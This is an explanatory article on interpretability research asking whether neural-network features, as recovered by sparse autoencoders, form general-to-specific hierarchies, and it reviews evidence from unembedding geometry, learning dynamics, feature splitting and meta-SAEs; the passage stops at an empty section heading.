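# Whether learned features in neural networks form coarse-to-fine hierarchies

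## What would it mean for a network's features to form a coarse-to-fine hierarchy?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model that rewrites each list as a short sum of pieces that people can often name. One piece may respond to commas, another to Hebrew script, and another to the Golden Gate Bridge. A large SAE yields tens of thousands of pieces in no particular order. Many researchers hope to find an order that runs from coarse to fine, with general concepts such as "punctuation mark" above specific ones such as "comma" and "question mark". They disagree about how far learned features have such an order and whether it comes from the network or from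 the SAE.

### Activations, directions and superposition

The lists of numbers are the network's activations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it computes one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for every token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) studied a small four-layer model trained on children's stories, whose vectors have 768 entries. Each vector is an arrow in a 768-dimensional space called the activation space.

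Single entries of the vector seldom mean anything on their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space instead. A well-known piece of evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. On this hypothesis an activation x is a weighted sum of directions w, with weights a that give the strength of each concept on that input:

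x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

A feature is a concept that the network represents in this way, though the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred one, which treats a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, the existence of the English phrase "punctuation mark" doesn't tell us whether the network has a feature for punctuation marks in general as well as features for particular marks.

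Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training toy networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This packing is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that a reading taken along one direction picks up a little of the other features.

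*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which three features are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If two are equally active, each reads at half its real strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. This scheme, called superposition, works because features rarely occur together. But a general concept is present whenever a specific case of it is, so hierarchies are an awkward fit for superposition.

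### How a sparse autoencoder works

For a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE estimates them from a large sample of activations, in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list f of non-negative numbers, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is a latent. Each latent has a column of D, which is its direction in activation space, so x̂ is again a weighted sum of directions. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following quantity small:

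‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, and λ sets the trade-off between lower error and fewer active latents. Many versions add a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with L0 values between 20 and 320. Even at an L0 of 320, the SAE uses less than half a percent of its latents on each token, on average.

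L0 is a count, so it gives training no smooth slope to follow. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the latents' activations, known as the L1 norm, instead. This penalty also falls when active latents get weaker, so activations come out too small. The TopK method drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input, so every input gets the same number of latents, however much there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. Some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that the latents kept for one token do not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The flexibility plausibly matters for hierarchies, since an input with three levels of description needs more latents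 than an input with one.

Latents and features are easy to confuse, and papers often use "feature" for both. The researcher chooses a dictionary's width, or number of latents. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live. Neither figure is a count of the concepts in the model, because a latent may match a feature, cover part of one, or blend several.

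### Parents, children and the shape of the hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a hierarchy through the relation between parent and child properties. The parent is more general, and the child is a more specific property within the parent's scope. Whenever the child is present, the parent is too, so a parent occurs at least as often as any of its children. For example, "punctuation mark" is a parent of "comma", because commas are one kind of punctuation mark. A child does not have to be a kind of its parent, however, and the paper also places "tennis racket" under "tennis".

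Some sibling features are mutually exclusive, such as comma and question mark, since no token is both. Other siblings can occur together, such as a tennis racket and a tennis serve in the same photograph.

The simplest way to represent a hierarchy with directions is to add them. Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data this way, giving each feature its own direction, allowing a child to occur only when its parent does, and summing the directions of the features present to get the activation. For example, if p is the direction shared by all punctuation, and c and q are the directions that distinguish commas and question marks, then a comma gives p + c and a question mark gives p + q. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of larger artificial test sets, likewise switches off any child whose parent is absent. It can also allow at most one sibling at a time, or make a child's strength depend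 on its parent's. Researchers can check a dictionary's hierarchy against the one they built into such data, but they have no known correct hierarchy to check against in a real network.

Pairs of features can join into longer hierarchies. For example, "punctuation mark" might sit above "mark that ends a sentence", which excludes commas and sits above "question mark". Grandien and colleagues then omit the direct link from "punctuation mark" to "question mark", because the longer path already connects them.

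The links can form a tree or a forest. A tree has one root, and every other concept has exactly one parent. A forest is a collection of separate trees, which suits a language model better because concepts such as punctuation and animals share no informative ancestor. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train a forest using several dictionaries of increasing width, where each latent has at most one parent in the next coarser dictionary. They leave the worst-matching 20% of candidate children without a parent, reasoning that some concepts belong to no taxonomy. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, attach parentless latents to an imaginary root, which formally turns a forest into a tree.

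A directed acyclic graph is looser still, since it allows a child several parents and forbids only loops. In the running example, a question mark is both a punctuation mark and a sign that somebody is asking something, as "who" and "why" can be. A tree can keep only one of these implications. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, object to single-parent methods for this reason and let each latent have no parent, one, or several. They acknowledge that this gives a method more chances to add false links, because latents that merely occur together, or nearly duplicate each other, can pass for parent and child. They therefore judge a child's whole set of parents at once, against smaller and alternative sets, instead of collecting links one by one. The graph fits the definition better, because "the child implies the parent" does not limit a child to one parent. The tree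 is a simplification that makes training and reading easier.

All these relations hold among features in a single layer's activations. The build-up from edges to whole objects across the layers of an image network is a hierarchy in a different sense.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A claim that a model's features form a hierarchy can be about the network, the dictionary, or the training scheme that produced the dictionary. Researchers sometimes offer evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

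As a claim about the network, a coarse-to-fine hierarchy means, for example, that the network represents the general category of punctuation as well as particular marks such as commas and question marks. The activations for all these marks share a direction p, and, on a more demanding reading, later layers use it. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels of strength. At the weak end, some decoder can extract the property from the activations. Near the strong end, changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the expected mechanism. A linear map can read a broad range of input properties even from the activations of untrained networks with random weights, so a classifier that detects punctuation from the activations is weak evidence that the network represents punctuation in this sense unless intervening on p also has the expected effects.

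As a claim about the dictionary, a coarse-to-fine hierarchy means that one latent fires on all punctuation marks, others fire on commas or on question marks, and the links between them are correct. The dictionary can lack this hierarchy even when the network has all the levels. A dictionary can describe the vector p + c with separate latents for p and c or with a single latent that points along p + c. The single latent is sparser, so a wide dictionary may replace the general latent with several narrow ones (feature splitting), or keep a general latent that does not fire on cases that a narrow one covers (feature absorption). The links may also be wrong even when the latents are right. Shen and colleagues point out that the standard scores for reconstruction, sparsity and the quality of individual latents do not measure whether the links are correct.

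The remaining claim is that a training scheme imposes an order whether or not the network has one. The clearest demonstration predates the current wave of SAEs. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), Rippel, Gelbart and Adams trained autoencoders by drawing a random cut-off b at each training step and deleting every unit after the b-th. The first unit is always present and late units rarely are, so reconstruction is best when the early units carry the most information. For a nearly linear autoencoder whose directions must be at right angles, they proved that the unique best solution is principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the data's variation each accounts for. Almost any data has such a ranking, but it orders components by importance, and later components are not special cases of earlier ones.

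Matryoshka SAEs apply a related pressure by requiring the first m latents of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. Shi and colleagues call this nesting a "researcher-imposed hierarchy prior".

A scheme can impose parent-child links as well as a ranking. Grandien and colleagues tested the H-SAE, a design by Muchane and colleagues in which each high-level latent has its own small low-level SAE, on activations from image models. Parents and children consistently fired together, as the architecture ensures, but hardly any children were more specific than their parents. The study measured specificity indirectly, by the similarity of the images that activate a latent, but noise in that measure would not easily explain a score near zero. At least in that setting, the imposed links did not discernibly correspond to a hierarchy of meaning.

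A scheme that assumes levels may uncover real levels that a plain SAE misses. Cao and colleagues note that standard training imposes no hierarchy on the latents, but a plain SAE still makes assumptions of its own. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed that each SAE design works best for concepts laid out in a particular way. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero, suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and take up the same number of dimensions each. They list categories with a hierarchical structure among the concepts that a flat boundary may fail to isolate. If so, a plain SAE that finds no hierarchy is weak evidence that the network lacks one.

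The inference in the other direction is also weak. Feature splitting directly shows how dictionaries of different widths divide up the same activations, though Luo and colleagues treat it as direct evidence of a hierarchy in the language model. Suppose that the activations for commas and those for question marks form two clusters close together. A narrow dictionary will tend to cover both with one latent, and a wide one will tend to give each its own, even if no later layer ever treats punctuation as a unit. Because the clusters are close, they do share a component, which is enough to support the weakest version of the claim about the network. Any stronger version needs evidence obtained from the network without using a dictionary.

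## Do networks themselves represent general and specific concepts in an ordered way?

The last step of a language model is a convenient place to look for a hierarchy without using a dictionary. In this step, the model turns its final activation into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the arithmetic is simple enough to work out what a vector for "animal" or "mammal" would have to do. The best-known evidence for a hierarchy in the network and the main dispute about it both come from this step.

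### How a concept gets a vector

Every token y has a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The model takes the inner product of its final activation λ(x) with each unembedding, and a larger product makes that token more probable:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The inner product of two vectors is zero when they are at right angles and grows as their directions get closer. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by ℓ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was.

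Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a concept's vector by how adding it changes the odds of the model's next token. They treat "animal" as the set of tokens that name animals. A child concept is one whose tokens all belong to the parent's set. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal relative to another. If it also favoured "cat" over "dog", the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "cat".

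Under this strict requirement, every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal direction, and every other word must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The gap between the two values gives the direction a length, so concepts become vectors that one can add and subtract. Park and colleagues compute these inner products after whitening, which rescales the vocabulary's vectors to have equal spread in every direction. They chose whitening because concepts that can vary independently (such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes) should be at right angles in the rescaled space.

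Now take the difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector. It has one value on all mammals, a lower value on all other animals, and zero on everything else, so it contrasts mammals with the remaining animals. That is a choice within "animal", which the animal vector must not affect. The two are therefore at right angles:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

A mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. If the animal vector has length 3 and the refinement has length 4, the mammal vector has length 5. This is the sum p + c from the punctuation example, with the added condition that p and c are perpendicular. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) later adopted this condition as a design principle for SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

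The vectors for sibling categories also form a shape called a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If a model can give "mammal", "bird" and "fish" any probabilities, their three vectors must form a triangle. If the vectors lay on one line, moving along that line could not make "fish" more likely without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird".

### What the WordNet tests found

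Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, choosing the direction along which those words had a high average value and varied little.

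The researchers tested the direction on the other 30% of the words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and the held-out words averaged close to 1 while random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out average also fell to about 0. A direction fitted to some animal words therefore also fits animal words left out of the fitting, which is good evidence for a shared component.

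Moving from "plant" towards "animal" changed the log-odds between plant words and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal words and reptile words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, though, so the log-odds did shift for many individual pairs. These changes follow from the unembeddings alone, so they describe the geometry of the output vocabulary but don't show what earlier layers do with the concept.

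The main test measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. A cosine is an inner product adjusted for length, and it is 0 when two vectors are at a right angle. The cosines were close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results on nouns. Without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

### Would unrelated words give the same picture?

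In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that Park and colleagues' results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where right angles arise easily. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. An untrained, random set of unembeddings also produced them. Words for joy and sadness came out perpendicular too, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This last result seems the least damaging, since Park and colleagues' definition requires a joy vector to give zero for every word that is not about joy, including sad ones.

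Golechha and colleagues explain the effect with an invented taxonomy. Whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles, and with at least as many dimensions as tokens it can make them all exactly perpendicular. Take six such tokens, a to f, each with a vector of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant", which is one kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

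ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a

The dot product of the lant and blegg vectors is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the blegg vector with itself, so the blegg vector is perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg. Their own version adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the dot product of the blegg vector with that difference −2, but averaging follows Park and colleagues' definition and supports the point. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair of token vectors perpendicular. Still, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

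One of Park and colleagues' controls replaces the true parent with a random category, and the cosine moves far from 0. It has to move if a and b are perpendicular and equally long, because the cosine between a − b and b is then −1/√2, or about −0.71. The control shows that high dimension alone does not produce the result, but it leaves open whether high dimension together with overlapping word lists does.

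Shuffling the unembeddings tests this. With all words included, the shuffled data also gave right angles, which Park and colleagues attribute to the child category's words being a subset of the parent's. They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for every category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. With these samples, the real unembeddings still gave right angles, while the shuffled ones gave a cosine of about −0.2.

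The gap arises because, when word vectors are unrelated, a child resembles its parent only through the words their samples share. Separate sampling removes some of these shared words. For a child with half its parent's words, simple averages then give a cosine of about −0.24. Real animal words resemble one another, so which words land in which sample matters much less.

The critics are therefore right that the right angle is weak evidence, and the simplex is weaker still, since almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms one. The finding that members of a WordNet category share a direction still holds. Held-out words confirm it, and arbitrary lists of words should not reproduce it. This supports the weakest version of the claim about the network, for many categories.

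### Where the pattern may come from

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real and attribute it to which words occur together. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text. On Wikipedia, they measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict, and found that this excess falls by about 70% with each step along the WordNet tree.

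From that decay they derive what the word vectors should look like. The excess for every pair of words goes into a square table, which can be decomposed into independent patterns (its eigenvectors), each giving every word a positive or negative number. For a balanced binary tree, they prove that the strongest pattern depends only on a word's depth in the tree. Among the patterns that separate branches, the strongest separates the two main branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker patterns make finer splits, such as birds from fish. Broad splits are stronger because more pairs of words contribute to them.

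Nava and Wyart found this coarse-to-fine order both in vectors they built from word counts, in the style of the older word2vec embeddings, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. The match was closer than in a baseline that kept the same words in each tree but shuffled their positions. They also generated artificial vectors from the fitted decay curve alone, without a language model, and repeated Park and colleagues' test with the separate 70% samples. The cosines were again near 0 for true parents but not for shuffled ones.

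A network could therefore acquire this geometry just by learning which words occur together, without any mechanism for handling categories. The hierarchy is still real, because the shared directions exist whatever produced them, and later computation could use them. But the geometry is not evidence that it does. The theory also does not yet cover the training of transformers, the type of network behind these language models.

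### Why broad distinctions come first in learning

Similar arithmetic can determine the order in which a network learns things. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied networks that only multiply their input by two weight matrices in succession. The networks learn to list the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

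A slightly expanded version of their example illustrates the argument. Suppose that all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent components, each with a strength s called its singular value. The component shared by all four items has a strength of √7, or about 2.6. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, while the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. The animal–plant distinction is stronger than these last two because it accounts for properties of all four items.

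Starting from very small weights, the network learns each distinction in a time of about

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the small starting value. Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, the time is proportional to 1/s, so the network separates animals from plants well before it separates canaries from salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that data with a tree structure generally give broader distinctions larger singular values, so the coarse-to-fine order follows.

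Learning broad distinctions first does not show that the finished network is organised from general to specific. In the same paper, a network with a single weight matrix learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time, because the 1/s drops out of its formula for learning time. It still converges on the same final mapping from items to properties as the network that learns broad distinctions first, so nobody could infer the order of learning from that mapping.

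The order also follows strength, which need not match generality. When Saxe and colleagues made middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ sharply from one another, that level gained the larger singular values and the advantage in learning. As with the ordered autoencoders of Rippel and colleagues, the ranking matches a taxonomy only when the more general distinctions in the data are also the stronger ones.

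### Does the order extend inside the network?

Researchers train most SAEs on intermediate layers, where Park and colleagues' method does not apply. Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model on single words or short names. The coarse-to-fine pattern was still above the baselines but much weaker than in the unembeddings.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear map could lead from a child concept to its parent inside four Llama and Qwen models. The concepts came from five domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) and included multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They kept only relations that the model could already answer correctly, fitted a separate map for each domain and depth, and tested each map on branches not used to fit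 it. For example, they fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations, with the other domains in between. The researchers also edited the model's activations on a prompt about where the Indian town of Silvassa belongs. They subtracted the vector for "part of India" and added the one for "part of Japan", and the model's answer changed to Japan. Such edits succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. On a shared set of test items, the success rate in the larger Qwen3 14B was only 12% to 55%. These edits are stronger evidence than anything from the unembeddings, because they acted on the network's working activations and changed its output.

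This evidence supports separate links more than a whole tree. Because each depth has its own map, the levels can disagree. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and they correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but then as a "fish". Maps fitted in one domain often identified parents in another, but edits based on them mostly failed there. The useful information occupied roughly 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and these were largely different for each domain.

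The perpendicular pattern also appears across many models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 44 vision and language models, representing each concept by the average over its examples, after whitening. Child and parent concepts had a mean cosine of 0.72, and the difference between them was, on average, perpendicular to the parent. The child–parent differences for two siblings had a cosine of −0.30. The pattern held at every layer. When an unrelated concept replaced the parent, the cosine between the difference and that concept was −0.71, as expected for unrelated vectors.

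As in the dispute over Gemma, the right angle is weak evidence. When a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the children's differences from it sum to zero. Whatever the children are, those differences then have an average dot product of zero with the parent and, on average, point away from one another. The 0.72 is stronger evidence because it shows that children keep much of their parent's direction.

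### A vision model and the ImageNet taxonomy

Image models can be checked against a taxonomy that does not come from word statistics inside the model. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. At each of the model's 40 layers, they trained an ordinary ReLU SAE with 12,288 latents on the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Their evidence therefore depends on a dictionary, but one with no levels built in.

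ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the leaves of a tree of WordNet categories. For each latent, the researchers listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes that activated the latent. A latent that fires on every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. The researchers also recorded how far the category is above the individual classes, because a latent that fires on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1.

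In early layers the class token carried almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. The closest thing to a general concept was a latent for seven bird species, with a coverage of only 0.119. By layer 36, 90 latents covered a category of several classes completely, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the taxonomy, which contradicts these results.)

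Those 90 latents are under 1% of the dictionary, and a latent can more easily cover all of a small category than all of a large one such as "bird". Whales also look alike, so visual similarity could produce a whale latent even if the network doesn't represent a taxonomy. The measure also scores each latent separately, so it doesn't show that a general whale latent fires together with latents for particular species, as a hierarchy in the dictionary would require.

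### What to expect of a good dictionary

Park and colleagues suggest that a dictionary store the vector for "animal" once and, for "mammal" and "bird", store only the refinement each adds to it. If the network's vectors are built as they describe, three complete vectors would overlap heavily and be hard to tell apart. The refinements of concepts that share a parent would often point away from each other, so the dictionary should not require every pair of vectors to be at right angles.

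A good sign that a dictionary had succeeded would be an animal latent that fires on animals not used to choose its label and that beats a baseline with shuffled words. The latent should count as part of how the model works only if editing it also changes the output in the expected way, as editing some of Sakata and colleagues' vectors did. Right angles between parent concepts and their refinements would not show that the dictionary had succeeded, since invented categories can produce them too.

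The results also favour a forest over a single tree, because the directions that worked for places did not work for people. There is little reason to expect the forest to be complete. The taxonomic pattern is faint in the middle layers of a language model, so a dictionary with a few well-supported branches would be more believable there than one that reproduced all of WordNet.

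## What happens to the features when a dictionary is made wider?

Researchers choose a dictionary's width before training, and the choice affects which levels of a hierarchy the dictionary can show. A wider dictionary has latents for some concepts that a narrower one missed. It also tends to replace broad latents with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Splitting can look like a hierarchy, with a general concept at one width and its special cases at a larger one.

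### From base64 to San Francisco

The first report of splitting, in 2023, compared dictionaries of different widths for a one-layer language model. At a width of 512, one latent fired on base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. At 4,096, three latents covered the same strings. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 containing ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters. The researchers identified the third pattern only after decoding the strings.

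The split matched a difference in the network's predictions as well as in the text. The model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits should not directly follow another. The digits latent accordingly raised the probability of digits much less than the letters latent did.

The researchers conjectured that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, many in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary summarises each cluster. They noticed that the refinement was more complicated than a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one width to the next.

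In 2024, researchers compared dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, including a group for earthquakes, had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have a latent, so some of the extra width goes to concepts that were too rare to get one in a smaller dictionary.

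*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition of splitting. Let θ be the set of inputs on which the broad latent fires, and θ₁ to θᵣ the sets for the narrower latents. In a split,

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ

and the narrower sets barely overlap. The lack of overlap fits the pressure for sparsity, because an input in several sets at once would need several active latents.

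### One latent in the TinyStories series

Bussmann and colleagues tracked feature splitting across SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, all trained on their small model of children's stories. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fires on words for female characters, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an example of feature absorption, the closest latent in the 1,000-latent SAE fires on most of the same words but often not on "Lily" and "Sue", which now have their own latents. In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original latent fired only on variants of "she", whereas a nested (Matryoshka) SAE of the same width kept a latent for female words in general.

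The direction of the "Lily" latent still includes the component that female words share, but someone who looks only at which latents are active can't tell that the network groups Lily with Sue.

To link latents across widths, Bussmann and colleagues measured how closely two latents' activations matched on the tokens where the latent from the narrower dictionary fires. They lowered the score if that latent's peak activation was much weaker than the other's, and kept links that scored above 0.6. Some latents had several parents, but the published trees attach each one only to its best-matching parent and so omit some of the measured links. The researchers also warn against reading the trees as a complete picture of the model. The female-words example clearly shows how a general latent can split, but it is one selected case and doesn't show how often this happens.

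### Which latents are new?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces stitching, a method for separating new latents from refinements of old ones. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can copy a latent, with its encoder and decoder weights, from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same layer. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and its output now includes it twice.

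The main experiments used eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE separately to the 768-latent SAE. Whether a latent helped depended largely on the cosine between its direction and the most similar direction in the smaller SAE. They therefore classed latents with a highest cosine below 0.7 as novel and the rest as "reconstruction latents", which are copies or refinements of old ones. A latent for the word "with" had a near-duplicate in the smaller SAE, with a cosine of 0.99, while the highest cosine for a latent for the phrase "make sure" was about 0.3.

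Bussmann and colleagues give the usual figure, that about a third of the latents are novel when the width doubles. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, puts it at 35%. The post's counts for this pair of SAEs give a higher share, with 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) novel. Of these novel latents, 628 lowered the error when added alone, and adding all of them lowered it by almost 10%. The cut-off is less reliable for the other group, since 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

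The 879 reconstruction latents only slightly outnumber the latents in the smaller SAE, so this doubling probably mostly copied old latents and added new ones, with relatively little splitting.

Adding reconstruction latents usually does harm, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for old latents instead. They linked every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose cosine similarity exceeded the cut-off, then replaced each linked group of old latents with the corresponding new ones. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, though most slightly increased the error on their own. The reconstruction latents therefore mainly made the description sparser, while the novel latents added information. The researchers could move smoothly from one width to the next by adding the novel latents and then swapping in the rest. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with a cut-off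 of 0.4.

Some of the apparent novelty could come from chance differences between training runs. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so chance would account for only about 6 of the 43 percentage points. Other SAEs are much less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features recurred. The type of SAE may explain part of the gap. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, notes that earlier research found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to be quite stable, and the GPT-2 SAEs had that penalty. For less stable types, a count of novel latents means little without a comparison at equal width.

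Another weakness of matching latents by direction is that it ignores whether they fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. They also show that when a broad latent splits ideally, into pieces that keep its direction but fire on separate inputs, each piece's activation similarity with the broad latent is √s, where s is the piece's share of the broad latent's total squared activation. With four equal pieces, each has a direction cosine of 1 with the broad latent but an activation similarity of only 0.5. In the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, the two measures agreed closely for cosines above 0.5, so this problem probably had little effect on the count of 657.

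### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, so they looked like combinations of old latents rather than pieces of a single one. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and represented each direction with about four of them on average.

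A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. The model picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

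The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary narrow SAE. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width, then retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So the directions in a wide dictionary are partly sums of directions in a narrow one, as one would expect if specific latents still contain general components. The decomposition is incomplete, though, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's directions.

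However, a meta-SAE finds components that directions share, whether through implication or association, so its decompositions don't amount to a hierarchy. "Scientist" is a parent of "Einstein" under the definition used for hierarchies, because Einstein's presence implies a scientist's. But "Android" doesn't imply "Californian cities", which is presumably one of its components because the two subjects occur in similar texts.

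The amount of sharing also depends on how the dictionary was trained. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on two dictionaries of 36,864 latents for the same network. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary and 42% in a Matryoshka one. Since the network was the same, at least some of the composition comes from the dictionary rather than the network.

### Feature families in text embeddings

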